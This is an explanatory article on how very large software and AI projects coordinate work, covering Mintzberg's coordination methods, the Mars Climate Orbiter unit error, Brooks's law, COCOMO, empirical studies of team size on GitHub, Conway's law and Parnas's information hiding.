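# Organising very large software and AI projects: coordination, staffing and governance

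## What has to be coordinated in a very large technical project?

In a very large technical project, hundreds or thousands of specialists build one thing that none of them could build alone, such as a spacecraft, an operating system or a particle detector. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now run such projects, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ in detail. Management scholars and engineers have long studied how these projects divide their work, who gives instructions to whom, and why so many finish late.

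### Dividing the work and fitting it together

Any organised activity requires people to split the work into tasks and then make the finished tasks fit together. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg built his 1983 textbook *Structure in Fives* on this pair of jobs and illustrated it with a potter. While Ms Raku works alone, coordination is no trouble because she holds the whole job in her head. With an assistant, talking is enough. With seven people in the studio, someone trips over a pail of glaze, and a batch of hanging planters comes out fuchsia by mistake. The potters are no less skilled, but they now face *coordination cost*, the time and errors that come from having to fit their work together, as opposed to doing it.

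Ms Raku could reduce the need for communication by giving each person more tasks, but each task would then cost more to carry out. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) credits Dessein and Santos with an economic model of this trade-off. A project with thousands of specialists is near the specialised end of the range because nobody can learn all of its trades, so it has to accept a great deal of communication.

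Mintzberg identified five ways of coordinating work. People can adjust to one another by talking, or one person can supervise the rest. An organisation can also standardise the steps of the work, as on an assembly line, or its result, as when a potter's assistant must deliver clay in four-pound lumps. Finally, it can standardise workers' training, which lets a surgeon and an anaesthetist remove an appendix together while hardly speaking. As work grows more complicated, organisations tend to move through these methods in roughly that order, then return to talking. Mintzberg's example was the first moon landing, where thousands of specialists began without knowing exactly what they would need to do and had to adapt to each other along the way. This is a real problem for large projects, because talking is also the method that breaks down soonest as numbers grow, though Mintzberg's argument rests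 on well-chosen examples rather than measurement.

The usual remedy is to reduce how much people need to talk. Two teams agree on an *interface*, the boundary where their parts, or the teams themselves, interact. They might settle the shape of a plug, the voltage on a wire or the units of the numbers in a file. Each team can then work on its own side without following everything on the other. NASA's handbook for systems engineers treats control of interfaces as crucial wherever a government, its contractors and distant teams share a job. How a project awards contracts also determines where some interfaces must be. Some interfaces can change only if every side consents, and late changes are the most likely to disrupt the cost or schedule.

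A mistake at a single interface can be enough to make a whole project fail, as happened when NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One team's software calculated the push from small thruster firings and wrote the figures to a file that navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. The interface document specified newton-seconds, but the software wrote the figures in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators took each push to be less than a quarter of its true size. Investigators later calculated that the lowest point of the spacecraft's path was 57 kilometres above the planet, well below the planned 226 and the minimum of 80 that it could have survived (NASA, *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report*, 1999).

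The interface document for Mars Climate Orbiter was correct, but nobody checked the file against it. Through the spring and summer, the navigators' calculations of the spacecraft's path disagreed with one another, and staff reported the mismatch only informally. The contributing causes listed by the investigators included poor communication between parts of the project and a navigation team that was too small and did not know the spacecraft well. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, laboratory director Edward Stone spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

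*Integration* is the work of joining parts and making them function as a whole, and the body responsible for it is the *systems integrator*. NASA tells its engineers to begin integration with the first concept of a system, because parts that work alone can interact in unintended ways. System tests and similar activities can take many years, and someone has to budget for them long before there is anything to test.

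### Why software is harder to divide than a building

Managers estimate and price divided work in *person-months*, a person-month being the work one person does in one month. A job of 120 person-months might occupy ten people for a year. The unit can mislead, because 120 people could finish that job in a month only if coordination took no time or effort. Under Brooks's law, a rule in software engineering, adding people to a late software project makes it later.

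Fred Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that much of the difficulty of building software comes from the nature of software. A construction crew can add ten identical floors by repeating the same work, but programmers merge matching parts into one and reuse it. A larger program therefore has more different parts, and because those parts interact, its complexity grows faster than its size.

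Software is also invisible. An architect and a client can look at a floor plan together and spot a missing door. A program occupies no space, so it has no such plan, and drawing its structure takes several overlapping diagrams that show the order in which steps run, the flow of data, and the dependencies between parts. Brooks thought this hampered the individual designer and, worse for a large project, made it hard for people to explain a design to each other.

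Software requirements also change during a project. Owners seldom alter a building, because everyone understands what it costs to move a wall. Software looks cheap to change, and the users who like a program most press for new functions. Software must also fit machines, laws and other programs that outsiders designed and keep changing. A small fault can make a whole system fail, whereas a cracked window leaves the rest of an office block usable. NASA lost a spacecraft because one file used the wrong unit.

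Brooks argued that better tools help only so far because they remove the "accidental" labour of expressing a design in code and leave the "essential" labour of working the design out. If accidental labour is a share *a* of all effort, a tool that eliminated it would speed the project up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The pace doubles if *a* is one half, but a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that high, though this was his judgement and not a measurement. The arithmetic is sound, but the limit applies only to tools that leave the design to people. *AI agents*, meaning AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction, could do design work too.

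A large program can't be understood from a drawing, so much of the knowledge of why it works as it does stays in the heads of the people who built it. That is why Brooks called *turnover*, the share of staff who leave and must be replaced in a given period, a "disaster" for software. Even at a modest turnover of 10% a year, a project with 3,000 people must hire 300 a year to stay the same size. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 365 of the original 3,000 remain after twenty years.

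### The basic forms of organisation

Line hierarchies and matrix structures set out who gives instructions within one organisation. Prime contracts, federations, volunteer networks and companies with outside investors are ways of tying people and money to a project. Projects usually combine several of these forms. The Mars orbiter project, for example, brought together a government laboratory and a private contractor.

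In a *line hierarchy*, each person answers to one superior, who answers to another, up to a single head. Early management writers recommended that no superior have more than six subordinates. At that ratio, 7,776 workers need 1,555 managers in five layers, and bad news from the bottom has to pass up through every layer to reach the head. A line hierarchy makes clear who decides, and *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* finds that extra layers can sometimes balance coordination with adaptation better than a single layer does. But it has trouble with problems that cross departments. Linn Stuckenbruck (1979) observed in *The Matrix Organization* that specialist departments tend to solve the part they understand and lose sight of the whole system.

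A *matrix organisation* gives a person two bosses, the head of a skill department and the manager of the current project. American aerospace firms developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. For their largest projects they had put everyone into one self-contained hierarchy, which works if the customer will pay for it but can leave several thousand people without work when the project ends. A matrix keeps specialists together between projects and lets several projects share them. However, project managers compete for the same people, the top executive has to settle disputes over priority, and quick decisions become harder.

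Stuckenbruck thought the benefits of a matrix organisation far outweighed its drawbacks, though his chapter, written for newly appointed project managers, relies more on experience than on data. He also cites the management scholars Davis and Lawrence, who had noticed that companies tend to abandon the matrix when money gets tight. That is a disadvantage for any project that has to outlast a recession.

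A customer that cannot manage a complex job itself may hire a *prime contractor*, which signs the contract and engages *subcontractors* for the parts. In American defence work, a prime contractor that may also set the requirements, choose the suppliers and test the result is called a *lead systems integrator*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010) explains that the Defense Department turned to such firms because it lacked in-house expertise, having cut its procurement workforce by more than half between 1994 and 2005. The same shortage left the department less able to judge the work, and it had no contract with the subcontractors. Supporters replied that private firms know fast-moving technology better than officials do. Critics feared that an integrator would write requirements to suit its own products and certify its own results, and that after a few years no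 rival would know the programme well enough to replace it.

In a *federation of independent institutes*, nobody can order a member to do something. *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Pippa Wells, 2022) describes how the big experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, work this way. Each university or laboratory supports its own physicists and signs a memorandum of understanding setting out its contribution, which is mostly equipment. Outside experts track the milestones. When a component runs into trouble, the head of the experiment, called the spokesperson, negotiates a solution with the institutes. One of these experiments, ATLAS, elects its spokesperson. It has over 5,500 members at more than 170 institutions in 40 countries, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. Because many bodies share the wage bill, the withdrawal of one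 need not end the project, but the arrangement depends on all members wanting the same result.

A *volunteer network* works without orders or wages. Contributors to open-source software pick their own tasks, and the licence lets anyone copy and change the result. Thousands can join because each needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. AI models are harder to build this way because a *training run*, the long computation that sets a model's numerical parameters from data, needs far more *compute* (computing hardware and the time to use it) than volunteers own.

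A *company with outside investors* sells part-ownership to raise money before it has profits. Its chief executive answers to a board of directors, and the investors expect a return. Most *frontier AI companies*, the firms that build the most capable general AI models, depend on this kind of investment and can raise it quickly. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, though outsiders knew little else about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Investors can also decline to invest again, and a company without products has few other sources of money.

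### A known goal and an unknown route

How well any of these forms works depends on the kind of project. When engineers work towards a known goal, they can state at the outset what the finished product must do and test whether it does. They can also split it into parts, write down the interfaces and estimate the person-months with some hope of being right. In open-ended research, nobody knows in advance which method will work, and often nobody can tell how much time or money the research will take or whether it will produce a result. A manager cannot specify the interfaces between parts of a method that has not been invented. The difference between the two kinds of work is one of degree. Reaching the Moon was an unusually clear goal, yet by Mintzberg's account the engineers still discovered much of the work as they went.

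Building AGI takes both engineering and research. The engineering includes building data centres, preparing data and keeping a training run going across thousands of chips. The research is working out how to make a model learn what current methods cannot teach it. People disagree about how much of each remains. Sutskever calls the period from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when progress came mainly from more compute and data. He expects research to lead again from 2026, give or take a few years. Scaling will keep bringing improvements, he said in remarks reported by The Decoder (2025), but "something important" will still be missing. He set out this view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he also called his own firm "squarely an age of research company", so he has a stake in it.

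If Sutskever is right, a project to build AGI cannot list all its parts in advance, and it needs people who are free to abandon a plan. If scaling is enough, the project looks more like construction, and whoever has the most money and compute has the advantage. Either way, there is no agreed test for AGI, so two people working on it could disagree about whether they had finished, which would not happen with a Moon landing.

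If AGI needs thousands of specialists for decades, the organisation building it would have to keep its funding through recessions and changes of government, and replace most of its staff without losing the knowledge of how the parts fit together. It would also have to be able to change course when research brought a surprise, and remain under somebody's control throughout. Both the "thousands" and the "decades" are disputed. AI agents may do much of the specialists' work, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. A small staff on a short project could manage with a form of organisation that would fail over thirty years, so the choice of form depends partly on how many people the project needs and for how long.

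## Why does adding people to a software project speed it up so little?

When a software project is too large or too late, managers usually hire more people, which often costs a great deal of money and saves little time. IBM learned this in the mid-1960s with OS/360, the operating system for its new System/360 computers. Nobody at IBM had built an operating system on that scale before.

### How IBM built OS/360

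Fred Brooks managed the System/360 hardware before taking charge of OS/360 in 1964. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years from 1963 through 1966. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, counting writers, machine operators, clerks, secretaries and managers as well as programmers. IBM delivered it late and at several times the estimated cost. It needed more memory than planned and ran poorly until several releases after the first. Customers still adopted it widely, and it became reliable.

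Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, asked Brooks why programming was so hard to manage, and Brooks wrote the book to answer him. Brooks thought that lack of calendar time had ruined more software projects than all other causes combined. He blamed managers' estimates, which assume that every task will go well. That assumption is reasonable for a single task but not for a long series of them. If a schedule has twenty tasks in sequence, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that they all do is only about 12%.

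Estimates in person-months also mislead managers, and how badly depends on the kind of work. Ten people can reap a field of wheat ten times as fast as one because they don't need to talk to each other, but adding people can't shorten a pregnancy. Software lies between the two. Brooks thought much of it was closer to pregnancy, because programmers often can't look for the next fault until someone has fixed the last.

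### Where the extra effort goes

Each person who joins a project already under way has to learn its technology, aims and plan. Newcomers can't divide this learning among themselves, so the total training time grows in proportion to their number. Experienced team members have to do the training, which takes them away from their own work on the project.

The manager must then divide the work again, say from three parts into five, and some half-finished work goes to waste. More pieces also have to fit together at the end, so testing takes longer. Brooks's rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. On those proportions, even if extra programmers cut the coding time to zero, a twelve-month project would finish only two months early.

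Communication grows fastest as people are added. If every person has to coordinate separately with every other, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and multiplying that by *n* counts each pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs, 50 people make 1,225, and 1,000 people make 499,500. In the team of 50, half an hour a week with each colleague would take each person more than 24 hours a week. In the team of 1,000 it would take about 500 hours, roughly three times the hours in a week. The formula therefore gives an upper limit that no large project reaches. Managers, written interfaces and modularity (dividing a system so that each part can be changed with little knowledge of the others) exist partly so that most pairs don't have to talk.

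Brooks combined these effects in a small example. Three people take on a job of 12 person-months, which should last four months, with a checkpoint at the end of each month. They reach the first checkpoint a month late, after two months. If only that first stage was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain, with two months left to do it. That would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

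In the third month, one of the original three people trains the two newcomers, so only the other two make progress, completing 2 person-months of work. That leaves 7 person-months, plus whatever the new division of labour and the longer tests have added. Five people can supply only 5 person-months in the fourth month, so the project still misses its deadline.

Without the helpers, the original three would have done their remaining 9 person-months in three months and finished at the end of month five. The enlarged team would finish at the same time if re-dividing the work and extra testing took 3 person-months, since five people would need two months to do the resulting 10 person-months (7 + 3). It would finish slightly earlier if they took less, and later if they took more. Brooks judged that the project would be just as late as if nobody had been added. The example therefore better supports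 the claim that adding people doesn't make a project finish sooner than the claim that it makes it finish later. The effect on total effort is much clearer, with 21 person-months instead of 15.

Adding four people instead of two would meet the original deadline if training were the only overhead, but a team of seven needs a different organisation from a team of three. Brooks worried most about the end of the third month, when the larger team has met no further checkpoint and the manager is tempted to hire again. He advised managers to reschedule once, generously, or to cut the job down. He acknowledged that Brooks's law was an outrageous oversimplification.

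### Few minds and many hands

One response is to keep the team small and highly skilled. A study that Brooks cites found that the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He applied the idea to OS/360 with deliberately generous assumptions. The team would have ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and its small size would save another factor of seven on communication. The 5,000 person-years of work would then take 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. Few computer makers could wait that long for an operating system, which might be obsolete by the time it was finished. Better tools, perhaps including AI agents, would shorten the wait in proportion to how much they raised each person's output.

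Brooks still wanted few people to design a system, to preserve what he called *conceptual integrity*. A system has this when all its parts follow one consistent set of ideas, so that a user who has learned one part can guess how the next will work. He thought it was the most important quality in a design, and that designers should leave out even good features that do not fit. His example was Reims cathedral, where eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the original plan.

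Brooks learned the value of conceptual integrity by choosing the wrong group to write the specifications of OS/360, which describe what the system does for its users. The manager of the design group had ten good people and asked for ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of a programming group had 150 people, who would otherwise sit idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the work to the larger group, which took the three extra months anyway and wrote worse specifications. He estimated that the resulting lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

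As a remedy, he proposed that a few *architects* decide everything the user sees and that other people decide how to make it work, much as a clock's face and hands can stay the same whatever mechanism turns them. He also proposed that programmers work in *surgical teams*, an idea he took from Harlan Mills. In a team of ten, one person, the surgeon, designs, writes, tests and documents a whole segment of the program. A copilot knows all of that code and can argue with the surgeon or take over. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps every version of the program, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

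Two hundred people organised this way form 20 teams, and only the 20 surgeons need to agree on the design, which leaves 190 pairs to coordinate instead of 19,900. Brooks had evidence from only one small trial, which had gone extremely well. He admitted that a job of several thousand person-years would also need a chief architect above the surgeons. The scheme depends on somebody being able to design the whole system before most of the staff start work, which is possible for an operating system but may not be for research into an unsolved problem.

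### What a bigger program costs

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, put the penalty for size into a formula. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which he published in 1981, predicts effort as

Effort = *a* × Size^*b*

where effort is in person-months, size is in thousands of lines of code, and Boehm fitted *a* and *b* to records of past projects. If *b* were exactly 1, a program twice as long would take twice the effort. Boehm's values ran from 1.05, for small teams on familiar work, to 1.20, for software that must meet tight constraints. At 1.1, doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.14, and at 1.2 it multiplies it by 2.30. These penalties look minor, but they compound. After ten doublings a program is 1,024 times as long and takes 2,048 times the effort at 1.1, or 4,096 times at 1.2.

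Boehm's exponent in COCOMO describes how effort changes with the amount of software to be written, while Brooks's law describes what happens when more people write the same software. The two effects tend to occur together because longer programs usually get bigger teams.

Later evidence for an exponent above 1 is mixed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes Lavazza and colleagues' analysis of industry records, which mostly found no reliable effect of scale in either direction. Projects in two programming languages and some upgrades to existing systems became more efficient as they grew, while projects in one other language became less efficient.

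### Do larger teams produce less per person?

Brooks had experience and arithmetic but few measurements. Researchers now have far more data, because GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, records each saved batch of changes to a program, called a *commit*, and who made it.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) examined 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers, covering about 581,000 commits by 30,845 people. They defined a team as everyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days, and measured weekly output in commits and in characters changed. Output per person fell as teams grew. They called this the Ringelmann effect, after a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling.

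*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) disputes that conclusion but gives the effect sizes. Among developers who were active in a given week, commits per person varied as team size to the power −0.24, and characters changed per person varied as team size to the power −0.36. A team twice the size therefore had 15% fewer commits and 22% fewer characters changed per active developer. When Scholtes and colleagues divided output by the whole team, including people who were inactive that week, the falls were 41% and 45%. On that measure, a doubled team produced only 10 to 19% more in total. Team size explained less than half of the variation on each of the four measures.

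Scholtes and colleagues linked two developers whenever one changed lines that the other had written. Productivity tended to fall most steeply in the projects where the number of links per person grew fastest with team size. This fits Brooks's argument that larger teams spend more effort on coordination, although it doesn't rule out people working less hard in larger groups.

Two years earlier, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi had reported the opposite in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014). Across 164 projects, the number of commits in a five-day window rose on average in proportion to the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The advantage faded in larger groups and disappeared above 30 to 50 active developers.

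They suggested that developers may stimulate one another, or that a larger group may be more likely to include one of the rare people who do most of the work. In the second case, having colleagues doesn't make anyone faster. The choice of measure may also contribute to the result. In the days before a release, more people work on a project and each does more, so a busy week can look like the benefit of a big team.

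Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to explain the disagreement. Scholtes was a co-author, so the study was not independent, but its design was more careful than that of either earlier study. They removed personal projects, copies and repositories that held no real software, then sampled 201 projects across the full range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711, with more than 100,000 developers in total. Larger teams produced less per person on all eight measures of output. By their coefficients, doubling a team went with a fall of 13 to 21% in output per person, or 22 to 30% when they compared teams with similar patterns of collaboration.

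Collaboration patterns also suggested how a study could find the opposite, that developers produce more in larger teams. Developers who changed the code of many different colleagues tended to produce more, and in small teams the number of such colleagues rises as the team grows. Most projects on GitHub are small, so a study that samples them at random and ignores collaboration can credit team size with a gain that comes from collaboration patterns. Developers produced much less when a high share of their edits were to other people's code, which is the situation Brooks wanted to avoid by giving each surgeon a whole segment. Above about 50 developers, the number of colleagues whose code each person changed stopped rising much, so large projects evidently keep the number of collaborating pairs far below the possible *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

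Maillart and Sornette likewise thought that the choice of projects explained much of the dispute, since most of the 164 were small and all of the 58 were large. Gut and Goldman checked this by running each research team's method on the other's projects. The table shows the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette and colleagues' projects | Scholtes and colleagues' projects |
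|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The answer depended far more on the method than on the projects. Gut and Goldman found a flaw in each method. Sornette and colleagues had averaged only the periods with a strongly significant trend, which discarded trends close to zero. Scholtes and colleagues had included each project's first months, when one or two founders often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes tiny teams look enormously productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects with growing returns under the Scholtes method from 29 to 76, out of about 207. When both methods were corrected and applied to all the projects, the gap between their results fell from 99 percentage points to 49.

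The early uploads could also have inflated the decline that Gote and colleagues measured. They dropped the largest commits, but Gut and Goldman found that a similar filter did not remove the distortion from Scholtes and colleagues' method. So the direction of Gote and colleagues' result is more credible than its size.

### What commercial projects paid for speed

Volunteers come and go, so a paid team may behave differently. QSM, a firm that sells software-estimation tools, keeps a large database of commercial projects. *History is the Key to Estimation Success* (Armel, 2016) reports a QSM comparison of 1,060 projects completed between 2005 and 2011. Half had teams of four people or fewer (median 2.1), and the other half had teams of five or more (median 8.5).

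For a program of 5,000 lines, the larger teams finished just over a month (24%) sooner, but they used three times the effort and produced more than twice as many defects per line. For a program of 50,000 lines, they finished only about 12 days (6%) sooner, with four times the effort and three times as many defects per line. In a separate comparison, QSM found that very large teams took about the average time, but their costs ranged from three times the average at 50,000 lines to almost eight times at a million.

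These figures don't come from experiments, and managers may put more people on jobs that are harder or already in trouble, which would make big teams look worse than they are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because QSM's data include only projects that delivered working software (Beckett, 2020). If overstaffed projects collapse more often, large teams do worse than these figures show.

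Larger projects justify larger teams. Among 1,920 projects that Armel describes, the team size that used effort and money most efficiently rose steadily with program size, starting at two people or fewer for programs under 4,000 lines. In another QSM analysis, lines of code per person-month rose with project size and fell with team size. A COCOMO exponent above 1 predicts that productivity falls as projects grow, but leaving out failed projects could account for some of the observed rise if large projects fail more often.

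### What survives of the law

All of these studies compare teams of different sizes. There is less evidence on adding people to a project that is already late, which is the subject of Brooks's law. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), an article by the software engineer Steve McConnell, mentions a British study in which about half the managers of runaway projects had responded by adding staff. McConnell doubted that this was always foolish. He argued that a late, chaotic project is usually much later than its manager believes, so newcomers have time to become useful, and that the law applies only near the end. Twenty years after stating the law, Brooks still defended it as "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth".

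The result of a 1999 simulation by Hsia, Hsu and Kung fell between them. Adding people to a late project always raised its cost, but delayed the finish only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. This agrees with the arithmetic of Brooks's example, where the larger team costs 40% more and may or may not finish later. A writer on the website of Communications of the ACM dismissed the law as an "old saw" in 2019, but accepted that 36 people cannot do in a month what three people do in a year.

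Taken literally, Brooks's law holds late in a project or where the work is mostly sequential. The broader claim, that adding people is an expensive and limited way to save time, has held up well in both open-source and commercial data. Hiring before the work has been divided avoids much of the lost time, because nobody has to divide it again or stop working to train newcomers.

For a project with thousands of specialists, the loss of output per person matters more than the delay. If output per person fell by 13 to 21% with every doubling from 10 people to 1,000, a hundred times the staff would produce between 21 and 40 times the output. Paid staff might do better, since these figures come from open-source teams, which gather many casual contributors as they grow. But the figures count code written, and a large team also has to make the code work together.

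## How is the work divided, and can work on an AI model be divided the same way?

How much coordination a large team needs depends partly on how its managers divide the work. Programmers and management scholars have studied since the 1960s how best to divide work and how a bad division affects the product. Most of their evidence comes from products that, unlike a trained AI model, engineers can build in parts and then join.

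### Systems that resemble their makers

Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organisation can only design systems that copy its pattern of communication. Fred Brooks later called this claim Conway's law. The Harvard Business Review had rejected the article because Conway had not proved the claim.

The argument starts with two diagrams. The first has a dot for each part of a system and a line between any two parts that have to work together. The second has a dot for each design group and a line between any two groups that communicate. If two parts work together, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, so a line joins those groups too. If two parts don't work together, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins them. The two diagrams are therefore identical when each group designs exactly one part.

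Conway gave the example of a research firm that assigned eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. The COBOL compiler, written by five people, ran in five phases, and the ALGOL compiler, written by three, ran in three. If Conway was right, managers rule out some designs as soon as they set up the teams, because groups that don't communicate can't produce parts that work closely together.

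His proof shows that the diagrams match but not why. It holds equally well if managers study the system first and then arrange the groups to suit it. It also assumes that two parts can connect only if their designers negotiated, but a programmer can now use a published interface without contacting the people who wrote it.

*How Do Committees Invent?* also explains why large systems tend to fall apart during development. The designers realise that the system will be big and hand out pieces of it before they understand the whole. Their manager encourages this, because a manager who misses a deadline without having used every available person looks incompetent. There are then too many people for everyone to talk to everyone else, so managers restrict communication, usually to the chain of command, and the system ends up with the same gaps as the organisation.

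Conway thought the most common cause of bad design was a design organisation that needed something to do. Brooks's decision to have 150 otherwise idle programmers write the specifications of OS/360 fits that description. Conway recommended organising people according to who needs to talk to whom. Those needs change whenever somebody finds a better design, so he wanted design groups to stay small and easy to rearrange.

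### Hiding decisions from other teams

Another way to cut communication is to divide the system so that groups have less to discuss. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed how to do this using a small program that makes an index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, keeping every version. "Pride and Prejudice" also yields "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

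Most programmers would give each step of the process its own module, with one to read the lines, one to make the shifted versions, one to sort them, one to print them and one to run the other four. All of these modules depend on how the program stores its lines in memory. Parnas proposed having each module hide a design decision from the others, which he called *information hiding*. Only one module then depends on how the lines are stored, and the others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of line 40. He compared the two divisions by listing design decisions that might later change.

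| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite if each does one step | Modules to rewrite if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Keeping an index of shifted lines instead of full copies | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | At least 2 | 1 |

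The same division saves time at the start of a project. Groups whose modules hide design decisions need to agree only on the names of a few requests and what each returns, whereas groups that each build one step must design the shared storage formats together before any of them can begin. Parnas acknowledged that modules that constantly query each other run slowly unless a special tool combines their code. He also admitted that he had made a mistake by specifying the order of the shifted lines, which the other modules didn't need and which ruled out some better designs. His evidence was one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, plus some class projects. But the reasoning doesn't depend on size, and a larger program has more decisions that might change.

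Ten years earlier, in 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, had explained why separable parts matter. *Product and Organizational Modularity* traces later research on matching organisations to products back to that work. Simon told a parable, retold in *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and so on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, Hora needs about 1,200 steps per watch, counting the repeated ones, and Tempus needs about 2.3 million.

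Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Groups working on separate parts can ignore the weak interactions for a while, but their effects add up, so somebody has to bring the groups together from time to time.

### Testing the match

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested Conway's law by comparing programs that do the same job but come from very different organisations. Companies employ small teams who work in one place under a manager, while open-source communities consist of scattered volunteers. If the law holds, the volunteers should produce more modular programs, because they have fewer chances to talk.

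They measured *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. Suppose a program has six files, where A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect four files (F, E, C and A). Adding up this count for all six files gives 15 out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is 42%.

In all six comparisons, a change to one file could affect a smaller share of the program's files, on average, if the program was open-source. That share ranged from 7 to 24% for the open-source programs and from 23 to 54% for the others. The widest gap was between two financial programs, at 8% for the open-source one and 47% for the other. In Solaris, a company's operating system, a change to one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average.

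The sample was imperfect. Companies rarely show outsiders their code, so some of the company products were programs that a firm had developed privately and later released, or that a small dedicated team had written. The open-source projects were all large successes. Volunteers may avoid a tangled program, so a modular design could be a cause of a large community as well as a result of it. In Conway's favour, the spreadsheet Gnumeric had 19 contributors, far fewer than any other open-source program in the study, and was the least modular of them.

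Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies across software, cars, aircraft, chips and other industries. Among those that looked for a match between the structure of the organisation and the structure of the product, within firms or between them, 70% found it clearly, 22% found it partly and 8% did not find it. The studies were not a random sample of industries, and more of them covered software than any other industry. Even so, the agreement across such different products supports Conway's law.

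Matching a company's structure to its product's design is not always good for the company, though. Colfer and Baldwin call it a trap for firms whose knowledge follows the current design too closely, because they miss new ways of fitting the parts together. MacCormack and colleagues cite research on makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, where market leadership changed hands with each new generation of equipment. In a fast-moving industry, it is safer for a firm to understand more than the parts it makes itself, so that it can judge work it has handed to others.

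Dividing the work too early is also risky. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to hand whole sections of its cars to suppliers and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms started again with face-to-face meetings and daily calls.

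Open projects were the main exception to the match. Colfer and Baldwin found no support for it in 56% of the studies that looked for it there. Developers of FreeBSD, a volunteer-built operating system, changed the same module on the same day from different parts of the world. They could do this because everyone could see the current code, test a change at once and undo it if it failed. In effect, they could get from the code much of the information that colleagues would otherwise have had to pass on. This works best for small changes that depend little on one another.

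### Faults and delays

Conway's law concerns the structure of a product, but managers care more about whether it works. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) asked whether an organisation's structure could predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. Several thousand engineers had worked on Vista. The researchers had data on 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, built from more than 50 million lines of code, and a record of failures in the first six months after release.

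The researchers calculated eight organisational measures for each binary. Three were the numbers of engineers who had edited it and were still at Microsoft, editors who had left, and edits. The other five described how concentrated responsibility was. One, for example, was how far down the hierarchy they could find a single manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. Another was the number of departments that had each made more than 10% of them. A statistical model used all eight measures to estimate the probability that the binary was failure-prone. They built the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

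They then compared the organisational measures with the usual measures of the code. In the table, *precision* is the share of binaries the model flagged as failure-prone that really were, and *recall* is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
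| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best on both counts, so they are a useful warning sign of faults. They are weaker evidence that reorganising would have prevented the faults, since a difficult component may attract many engineers from many departments and then fail because it is difficult. The numbers of editors and edits also partly measure how unstable the code was, and all the data came from one product.

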